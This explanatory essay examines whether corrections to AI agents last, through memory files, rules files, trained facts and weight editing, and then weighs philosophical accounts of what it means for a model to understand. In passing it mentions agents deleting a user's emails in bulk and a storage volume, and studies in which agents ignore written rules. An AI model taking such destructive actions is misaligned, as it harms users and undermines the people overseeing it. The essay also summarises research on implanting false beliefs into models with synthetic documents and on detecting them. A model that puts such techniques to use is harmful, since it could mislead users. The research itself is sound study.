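Most of the corrections discussed so far lasted only as long as the conversation. After deleting Summer Yue's emails, OpenClaw saved a rule against bulk operations to its memory so that later sessions would have it. Developers can also train a correction into a model's weights, so that the model doesn't need a saved rule. Both kinds of correction outlast the conversation, but they may still have little effect on what the model does.

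### What a saved note preserves

An agent's "memory" is usually text that the harness saves and later puts back into the context. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that Cline and Gemini CLI save rules, Codex CLI extracts notes from past sessions, and OpenCode keeps the full record of each session. Five other agents kept nothing between tasks.

At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the user's instructions and notes the model has written based on the user's corrections. Anthropic's documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model generates, users need a hook, which is a check that the harness runs before a tool call. OpenClaw's saved rule may also be only text that the model reads. If so, it is more likely to be in the context than the instruction Yue lost to compaction,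 but it is no more binding.

A note can also record a correction badly. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memory of two agents. After the user revised a value, one agent still held the old one in 27 to 47 percent of cases. The other stored proposals that applied only in certain situations, but kept that restriction for just 4 to 11 percent of them. With the restriction lost, "Put the day first in this newsletter" could easily become "The user wants the day first".

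Such errors matter more if the agent follows its notes closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90 percent of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

### Four months with a simulated user

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn how a user likes to be helped, for example whether to ask before acting or how much to explain. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, each worked with an agent for 99 sessions covering four months. The users never named their preferences as settings and only reacted to what the agent did. Each user had 28 preferences, half for work and half for personal matters, five of which changed during the sessions.

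In the final tests, the agent had to choose a setting and then do the task using that setting. The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the agent had | Right setting | Right in both contexts, where work and personal settings differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| A memory file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
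| Three systems that search stored memories | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| The correct setting, given in the prompt | about 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2 percent of the time, so the memory file helped only modestly and the search systems didn't help at all. In two cases that Li and colleagues examined closely, the search systems had stored the preference but didn't retrieve it. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder. When a similar decision came up, one system retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

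Natangelo describes a more dangerous version, in which a user mentions a food allergy in one session and the chatbot doesn't account for it when planning meals four sessions later. A search for text about meals may miss the allergy note, even though the allergy should rule out some meals.

The memory file helped agents keep up with changed preferences, but they often applied a preference from one context in another. For example, a user asked for one task at a time in a personal session, and the file recorded this as a general rule. Agents then worked that way at the office too, where the user wanted something else.

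The last row of the table suggests that agents could nearly always choose correctly once they had the preference in a clear form. But they didn't always do what they had chosen. On the five hardest of the 30 settings, giving the agent the answer raised correct choices from 33 to 96 percent, while the share of replies that a judging model rated a good fit rose only from 24 to 59 percent. For example, one agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

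Better storage can't close this describe-use gap, because the agent already had the right preference in its context. However, Li and colleagues picked these five settings because their scores were low. In the other 25 settings, correct choices led to a fitting reply 95 percent of the time. The hard settings mostly required the model to write less than usual or to ask more questions before acting.

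Memory may help more with other tasks. In a study with human participants, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found that overall satisfaction with agents that had memory rose from session to session, and that the agents' notes became more detailed over time.

### Rules that coding agents keep and break

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from coding agents' context files against the changes the agents had made to real projects. Average compliance was 59.8 percent, but that figure doesn't describe a typical instruction, because agents followed most instructions either always or never. Even perfect compliance doesn't show that the file made a difference, since an agent may comply with a rule it never read if the rule matches what it would do anyway.

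Whether an agent follows a rule seems to depend on the kind of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules for AI-written contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 37 percent of valid runs. No agent followed a rule that required it to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. Without a reminder, the agents opened the main policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so they may have broken rules because they hadn't read them. That may not fully explain the lack of handovers, since there were none under any condition. However, some of these results come from as few as nine runs and are compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

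OpenClaw's rule against bulk operations also requires restraint, so these results are a reason not to rely on it alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system that turned written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with that system and 67.0 percent when the rules were only in the prompt. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, such checks don't depend on the model following the rule.

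### Facts that a model learns in one direction

A model doesn't have to look up a correction that was trained into its weights. But in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can learn a fact through training and still be unable to answer an obvious question about it. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each, then asked it for the description given the name, and vice versa.

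| Order in training | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned who Barrington was couldn't name the film's director. The correct name was no more likely than a random name from the training data. Yet models can easily make this inference when the original sentence is in their context.

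Next-token training offers a partial explanation. A sentence that starts with the name trains the model to predict the description after the name:

$$P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

Nothing in that sentence directly trains the opposite prediction, $P(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$.

In another experiment, closer to a user's correction, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. After training on the wording "Answer *question* with *answer*", the models gave the required answer over 80 percent of the time. With "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", which means the same, they did so less than 7 percent of the time. The models had learned the text of the instruction in both cases, but they usually followed it only when the question came first.

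They also tested GPT-4 on real people, and it could name a parent of 79 percent of the celebrities they asked about. When they took only the pairs it had got right and gave it the parent, it could name the celebrity child just 33 percent of the time. Sentences about Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, start with her name less often than with his, which would fit the explanation above.

Later work suggests that the curse comes from how developers train models and is not a limit on language models in general. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a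 text suffer less from the problem. It also warns against reversing too much, since "Paris is a city" doesn't mean that any city is Paris.

### The new Prime Minister and the old one's wife

Instead of training on many sentences, researchers can try to change a single fact by editing the weights that seem to store it. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether such edits also change the answers that depend on the fact. In their main example, they replace Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister and ask who is married to the Prime Minister. The model has to combine two facts:

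$$\text{UK} \xrightarrow{\text{head of government}} \text{Rishi Sunak} \xrightarrow{\text{spouse}} \text{Akshata Murty}$$

An edited model may correctly name Sunak as Prime Minister and then say that the Prime Minister is married to Carrie Johnson, the wife of former Prime Minister Boris Johnson. The edit changed who the model names as Prime Minister, but the model may also directly associate "the Prime Minister's wife" with Carrie Johnson. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar direct association in Claude, which linked Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas.

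Zhong and colleagues tested mostly made-up edits on GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights. After editing with a method called MEMIT, the model recalled 96.2 percent of the new facts but answered only 7.0 percent of the questions that combined several facts. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5 percent of such questions, although it could recall every fact involved. The model therefore already had trouble combining facts, and editing made this much worse. Having the edited model write out its reasoning raised its score only from 7.0 to 11.8 percent.

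*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) proposes six tests for the consequences of an edit. The table uses the paper's example, an edit that gives the singer Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the model should now answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
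| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Unrelated facts | His mother is the same person as before |

Methods that edited the weights averaged between 38 and 66 percent on these tests, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better. For a Llama model on randomly chosen facts, this approach scored 82.5 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for an editing method called ROME.

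They also sampled the failures. After ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of the sampled failures. More often it declined to answer or produced something unrelated. Old answers such as Carrie Johnson are therefore probably not the most common kind of failure, and an evaluator who looked only for them would miss most failures.

Zhong and colleagues proposed leaving the weights alone and storing the new facts outside the model. The model splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the stored facts. If the question is who the Prime Minister is married to, the model might first answer that Johnson is Prime Minister, find the stored correction that it is now Sunak, and then look for Sunak's spouse. This method did much better than editing the weights. It works like a memory file that the model checks at every step, so a correction can influence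 an answer even when the question doesn't mention it.

Both studies used old models, but newer research still reports related problems. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) finds that models fail at multi-step reasoning when new facts conflict with what they have learned. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models trained on questions about one new fact at a time often failed when they had to combine several. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to restate the changed fact in their reasoning text before using it. In one example, the changed fact is that Donald Trump is the British Prime Minister, and the reasoning goes from that fact to his wife, Melania Trump.

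### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept a false fact. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 they wrote. The second was editing the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method. The third was training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They tested 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

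Their first group of tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the fact when nobody asked about it. Tasks included writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models that got the fact from prompts or synthetic documents usually passed. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly, but AlphaEdit was designed for single associations, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into short claims to use it.

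The second group measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it plainly contradicted basic knowledge. Having the models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

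In one of the exceptions, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This reverses the usual gap, in which a model can repeat a correction but doesn't act on it.

For the third group, Slocum and colleagues used probes to see whether the model represented the false fact like a true one. After both prompting and document training, ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. These probes therefore couldn't distinguish a belief that would survive an argument from one that wouldn't.

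The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. After the model was trained on synthetic documents, these probes still detected most of the false facts, but they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

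*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on such documents may still be playing a role, or may treat the fact as true only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play. Models told to pretend a fact was true answered direct questions well but did poorly when they also had to scrutinise their reasoning, unlike models trained on documents.

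This training is a lot of work for a single correction. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80 with the model the researchers mostly used. They also had to mix in ordinary web text and mark the synthetic documents, because otherwise the trained model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid retraining a model for each fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting the fact each document was about in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 percent to 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and to 86 percent after training on 10,000.

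Part of that rise doesn't matter to someone correcting a model. The original model often went along with the fact but was marked as failing because it said where the fact came from. A user wouldn't mind a model saying "you asked for the day first" if it then wrote the date correctly. The trained model also gave in to pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Still, the experiment shows that training can change how much a model relies on a note without putting the note's content into the weights.

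### From one answer to the others

Slocum and colleagues also varied how diverse the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. The sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description of the fact to documents covering many kinds of text and situations. Greater diversity hardly affected how well the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks.

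A model can therefore learn to recite a correction from repetition alone. Changing its other answers apparently requires either training that connects the correction to many situations or a way to look up the correction when a question depends on it without mentioning it. The 30 paraphrases about Daphne Barrington provided neither, because they all put the name first.

To test whether a model has learned the correction "put the day first", someone should give it new tasks involving dates in new sessions, with and without the memory file. The difference in results would show how much of the correction's effect depends on the file.

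It is less clear whether varied documents would work as well for such a rule, because Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and leave open whether their results extend to norms. A model that accepts 450°F only has to change a number when it writes a recipe, whereas a model told to be brief has to change how it writes every reply. In Li and colleagues' study, brevity was one of the hardest preferences for the agent to carry out, even when it had chosen that preference correctly.

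## What it would take to say that such a system understands

Measuring how often a model puts the day first in new sessions, with and without its memory file, doesn't settle whether it understands the rule. That depends on what counts as understanding, and GPT-4o's rhyme is a good case for comparing accounts of it. GPT-4o could define the ABAB scheme and tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but it still used "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out". Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that its understanding was only apparent. Other accounts of understanding lead to different conclusions, and on some of them the conclusion would be the same even if GPT-4o had written "shout".

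### Verdicts that don't depend on the mistake

Queloz and Beckmann call people "deflationists" if they want to describe language models in mathematical or statistical terms and avoid words such as "understand". They include Titus (2024), Floridi (2023), and Bender and Hanna (*The AI Con*, 2025). On this view, GPT-4o turned text into numbers, multiplied matrices and produced likely words. The same kind of process would have produced a correct "shout" instead of "soft", so they would say the model lacked understanding either way. Searle's Chinese room argument leads to the same conclusion.

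The sceptics can explain the rhyme simply, without assuming that the model understood the scheme and then failed to use it. A model could learn to reproduce a common definition of ABAB without representing any sounds, and "soft" resembles "frost" and "lost" in the other lines.

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends AI cognition on philosophical grounds. Queloz and Beckmann place them among writers who freely apply ordinary mental terms to language models. Someone who does this could say that GPT-4o understood ABAB and slipped, like a poet who writes a bad line and notices the fault on rereading. The model's correct explanation and its correct judgement of the two words both support this. Queloz and Beckmann object that the ordinary term brings expectations with it. If we say someone understands rhyme schemes, we expect them to be able to write a four-line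 poem that follows one.

Queloz and Beckmann report that Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against judging models by a conception of understanding that fits people. Mancoridis and colleagues reason in this way when they argue that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. That inference may fail for a system whose abilities are organised differently, but so may the opposite inference, from a good definition to the ability to use it. Showing that a failure is unlike human failures also doesn't make it less serious, because someone who asked for an ABAB poem still gets a bad one.

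### What the model would have to contain

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model has to contain. The last column of the table applies them to the poem.

| Kind of understanding | What the model contains | In the rhyme example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that links the different forms in which one thing appears | A feature for the sound that "out", "shout" and "doubt" share |
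| State-of-the-world | Connections between features that represent facts and track changes | The fact that this poem's first line ends in "out" |
| Principled | A compact circuit that takes the place of many memorised facts | A procedure for finding a rhyme for any line in any scheme |

Tarng and colleagues (2025) identified a feature for eyes that has been cited as an example of conceptual understanding. It activates for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in ":)" and for computer code that draws eyes.

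A good example of the principled kind comes from a small network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2). At first the network seemed only to memorise its training examples. A researcher left it running over a holiday and came back to find that it could also do sums it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that such a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles:

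$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{m}, \qquad \theta_a + \theta_b = \frac{2\pi(a+b)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number at which counting starts again. A full turn returns the angle to its starting point, so the procedure works for every pair of numbers without storing an answer for each.

Since one model can contain both crude and sophisticated mechanisms, Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism handles a given task. GPT-4o may have drawn its definition from memorised text and used features for sounds to judge "out" and "soft". It may have chosen the word "soft" because of a tendency to match nearby words. If so, applying their framework would produce a separate verdict for each answer and none for the model as a whole.

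Freeborn gives four criteria for what he calls systematic understanding. The system must contain an adequate model of the thing it is supposed to understand. That model must track the relevant property without memorising it. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must connect the model to the thing. The system must also be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

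The requirement about memorising is easy to illustrate with rhymes. A system could store the answer for every pair of words, which for 1,000 words means 499,500 pairs. It could instead store the final sound of each word and compare sounds, which takes 1,000 entries and extends easily to new words. One way to tell these apart is to change something that shouldn't matter:

$$\hat{p}(S,\omega) \approx \hat{p}(S,\pi(\omega))$$

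In this example, $S$ is the system, $\omega$ is the poem, $\pi(\omega)$ is a poem on another subject with the same line endings, and $\hat{p}$ is the sound that the system's chosen word supplies. A system that tracks the rhyme should supply the same correct sound for both poems, which we can't check with only one.

Freeborn leaves language models to later work, so any verdict on GPT-4o is an extrapolation. GPT-4o may meet the criteria for understanding when it judges whether two words rhyme, if it does as well on many other pairs. When it filled the gap, it failed the last criterion, because it didn't use whatever model of rhyme it had to find a correct word. Its bridge principles may also be weak, because they include the way software divides words into tokens, which needn't match sounds.

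GPT-4o's correct definition counts for little on this account. Freeborn allows for tacit understanding, such as a physicist's ability to catch a ball without calculating. A system that reliably completed ABAB poems but couldn't define the scheme might therefore understand it better than GPT-4o did.

Freeborn also proposes that deep learning systems tend to acquire real but "fractured" understanding, in patches that each work in a limited range of cases. Once the patches work well enough, training puts little pressure on the system to reorganise them into general principles. GPT-4o's mixed answers fit this hypothesis, but testing it would take more than one poem because it allows for both successes and failures.

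### When an internal model isn't enough

Both accounts look for something inside the system that matches its subject matter. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system can have this and still fall short of human understanding. They dispute the claim that a system understands if it has a world model, but they don't deny that AI systems could understand. A world model is an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

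They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which someone builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, the builder places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the network finds a divisor, the dominoes in another row fall. Those dominoes never fall, and someone asks why. A system that tracked every domino could answer that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. A better answer is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about the position of any domino.

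Their other cases are similar. A mathematician can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. A student can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" among the states that the system represents. Gupta and Pruthi answer that anyone who can add such abstract states after each failure can make the theory fit everything, so it explains nothing. This is a fair complaint about a theory that places no limits on states, but it is weaker against claims about a particular network, because researchers can look for a feature that represents primality and, if they find one, change it to see whether the answers change.

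Gupta and Pruthi don't discuss GPT-4o's rhyme, but their argument suggests that even answering "shout" wouldn't have been enough to show understanding. A system could track every line ending and sound without understanding why a poet would choose alternating rhymes. That seems right about understanding poetry, but a user who only wants the gap filled correctly doesn't need the system to understand that much.

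### Many mechanisms and one answer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, then adds its own. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others just count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver one verdict. In a model, the panels correspond to layers, the notes to active features, and the verdict to the next token.

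They call this polyphony, after Mikhail Bakhtin's description of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but say that in people the abilities to explain, apply and check a rule go together often enough for us to treat them as having a single source. In a language model, explaining the ABAB rhyme scheme and completing a poem may depend on separate mechanisms.

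Their account relies on what they call sound circuitry, meaning features, connections and circuits that match the relevant structure of a subject closely enough to give reliable answers if the model uses them properly. In one of their examples, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

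Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude reached the answer "visual disturbances" through features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. A direct association between the words in the case and "visual disturbances" could have produced the same answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is good evidence that Claude used the connection between the disease and its symptoms, though only for this type of case.

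A model can also produce correct answers through an unsound internal mechanism. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, because some names had appeared mostly in positive reviews or mostly in negative ones. Swapping in a name with the opposite association often reversed the classification.

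By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when it has sound circuitry for the task, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. The circuitry can vary from case to case, and it can combine parts that would be unreliable alone, like the two paths Claude used for addition. A mechanism that compares spellings would wrongly treat "cough" and "dough" as rhymes, but it could belong to sound circuitry if another mechanism ruled out such pairs.

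### Four ways to have it and not show it

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks sound circuitry. Queloz and Beckmann give four reasons why a model with sound circuitry might still fail. The table applies them to the rhyme and, for comparison, adds the case where the circuitry is missing.

| What went wrong | What it would mean for "soft" | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Circuitry missing | GPT-4o can't work out which words fit | Better initial training on text |
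| Dormant | It has a mechanism for finding rhymes, but a gap in a poem doesn't activate it | Further training |
| Misapplied | The mechanism looks for a rhyme with "frost" or "lost" and settles for a near match | Further training |
| Outvoted | The mechanism favours "shout", but others favour "soft" more strongly | Further training |
| Short of computation | GPT-4o has to choose a word before it can work out which sound the line needs | Room for reasoning text |

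Researchers have found examples of each kind of failure in other models. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found arithmetic mechanisms in Llama 3 that activate only for certain ranges of numbers and are otherwise dormant. The taxi model misapplied a good map when it lost track of its position. In the syllogism case, other mechanisms outweighed the ones that assessed the syllogisms correctly. A model that has to answer immediately can do only limited computation, and writing out its reasoning first can allow more.

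Queloz and Beckmann don't say which of these explains the rhyme, because one can't tell from GPT-4o's answers. They still suggest that "polyphonic understanding" may be a better description than Mancoridis and colleagues' "illusion", since GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake.

This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. By their own definition of understanding, GPT-4o didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", since sound circuitry didn't control that output. Whether it understood the scheme when it defined it depends on how it produced the definition, and a memorised sentence would look the same as one that came from sound circuitry. The film reviews show why a correct answer can't settle this. So GPT-4o may have understood the scheme when it explained it, when it checked the rhyme, both times or neither time.

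They also separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the model activates that circuitry, applies it correctly and lets it control the output. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model's circuitry finds a correct rhyme 99 percent of the time but controls the output in only 60 percent of poems, and the model fails on the other 40 percent. It will complete about 59 percent of poems correctly. A second model's circuitry always controls the output but finds a correct rhyme for only 60 percent of words. Their scores are almost the same, but the first model mainly needs better control and the second needs better circuitry.

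### Do sceptics use the concept under another name?

Queloz and Beckmann argue that sceptics can't do without the concept of understanding for long. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Calling the model a pattern-matcher doesn't help her, because that is equally true when the diagnosis is absurd. She needs to know whether the patterns it matched reflect the causes of the disease or only the wording of medical texts. Once she bases her trust on this distinction, they say, she is using the concept of understanding, even if she doesn't call it that.

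A doctor can't judge a model's diagnosis from its record alone, because a model could score 95 percent on a test of diagnosis by using shortcuts that fail on her patient. Looking only at its results on similar patients doesn't solve this, since which patients are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She therefore has to ask whether the process behind the answer is sensitive to causes, whether the answer would stay the same if irrelevant details changed, and whether the diagnosis fits the model's predictions about the course of the disease. Philosophers have treated each of these as a mark of understanding.

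This is a good reply to anyone who thinks "it's just statistics" is all a user needs to know. It is also a good reply to people who don't care how a model works as long as its output is good, since the doctor can't yet tell whether this output is good. But a track record is often more useful than it is in this example. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. For a common illness, a large trial of the model on ordinary patients might be enough.

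A sceptic can also accept the distinction and deny that it is about understanding. An engineer can inspect a thermostat, find that it responds to the temperature of the room and not to sunlight on its case, and therefore trust it. Few people would say that the thermostat understands temperature. A sceptic could likewise say that GPT-4o detects rhymes reliably in pairs of words but not in gaps, which tells a user what to rely on. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that this vocabulary serves part of the same purpose as "understanding". They may well be right, but a sceptic who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience, or a connection between words and things, was denying that the system has those. The argument makes a stronger case that users need the distinction than that it should be called "understanding".

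### Does the new definition change the subject?

Someone might object that Queloz and Beckmann have described reliable machinery and merely called it "understanding". Their closest answer is that they are deliberately revising the concept for AI. They keep its connection with trust, tie it to what researchers can find inside models, and drop the presumption that someone who explains well will also perform well.

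*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why the connection between understanding and trust might matter most. People depend on the abilities of others, such as pilots and doctors, but can seldom watch them handle every situation that could arise. So they look for a state of mind that makes someone likely to cope with new cases, and they can test for it fairly quickly by asking for an explanation or posing a hard problem. On this hypothesis, the concept of understanding developed to help people decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. A revised concept that still helps with those decisions can reasonably be considered a concept of understanding.

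But the old concept is useful partly because it is easy to apply. A patient can ask a doctor two questions and learn something about how she would handle a third. With GPT-4o's rhyme, a good explanation was a poor guide to performance, and if such cases are common, users lose that shortcut. Looking for sound circuitry instead takes much more work, so although the revised concept has the same purpose, most people can't use it in the same way.

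The two papers also define understanding somewhat differently. The companion paper requires a mental model that captures a subject's structure and helps to predict and compress information about it, but doesn't explicitly require that model to control behaviour. If GPT-4o had an excellent model of rhyme that other mechanisms overrode, it would apparently understand rhyme by this definition even as it wrote "soft". On the polyphonic account, its understanding would be deep but have a weak hold on its behaviour, and it wouldn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft". The second description is more useful to someone deciding whether to ask GPT-4o for a poem.

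### Checking the largest models

Nobody can yet trace everything that happens inside a frontier model, so critics could say that the definition can't be applied where it matters most. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a complete account isn't necessary. Researchers can study one type of task at a time and gather partial evidence on whether sound circuitry is present, when the model activates it, whether it controls the output, and over what range of cases. Developers have begun to publish some evidence of this kind in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

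They also cite a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026) of reasoning models, which developers make by training a base model further. Reasoning models make recognisable moves in their reasoning text, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The researchers found signs of the same moves in the base model's activity. When they used a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudged the base model's activity towards it, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared. So the base model could already make the moves but didn't reliably make them at the right time, which in Queloz and Beckmann's terms means that its understanding had more depth than hold.

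People without access to a model's internal activity can still collect indirect evidence. To test ABAB rhyming, they could give the model many unusual poems, change their subjects, move the gap to another line, and switch to an AABB scheme to see whether the answer changes as it should. They could also ask the model to name the required sound before choosing a word. If that removed most of the errors, lack of computation would be a plausible cause, although naming the sound could also have activated a dormant mechanism. Users could learn from these tests roughly when to trust the model with a poem, but they would struggle to separate depth from hold.

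Even full access to a model wouldn't settle what counts as a correct answer. Queloz and Beckmann define sound circuitry relative to a standard that someone has to specify independently. Specifying that standard is easy for ABAB but harder for many of the rules users give agents. The wording and purpose of PocketOS's git rule, for example, had different implications for deleting a storage volume, so circuitry that was sound for one reading would be unsound for the other.
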